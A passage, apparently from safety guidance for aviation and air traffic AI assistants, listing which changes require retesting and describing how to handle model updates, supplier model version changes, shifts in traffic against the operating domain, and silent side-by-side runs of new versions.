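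| New aircraft type for a cockpit assistant | Every emergency and normal procedure for that type, trials with pilots, and the old types if they share the software |
| New transfer agreement or handbook revision | Tests that the assistant uses the new text, every procedure the revision affects |
| Model update or retraining | All scenario families, including old sites, then a silent run and a new check of the alarm thresholds |
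| New display or division of work | Handover and trust trials with staff |

A model update needs the widest retest because retraining can damage skills that the developer didn't mean to change. The alarms also need checking, because a novelty detector built on the old training data may flag situations that the new model has learned, and a set of old models can't show which situations are difficult for the new one.

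If the assistant calls a language model over the internet, the supplier may replace the model without the unit's knowledge. The contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to give the unit enough notice to repeat the tests before withdrawing that version.

Traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. An airline may start a night service with heavier aircraft, or a closure abroad may push more flights through the sector. The unit should compare its recent traffic with the ODD every month and repeat the scenarios for any condition that has become much more common, even if it is still within the stated range.

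Unlike at the first installation, the unit can compare an update with a version already in use. It can run the new version silently while controllers use the old one, and give reviewers only the cases where the two differ in a way that affects safety or workload. If the new version later causes trouble, the unit can go back to the old one, as long as the old one still works with the current routes and documents.
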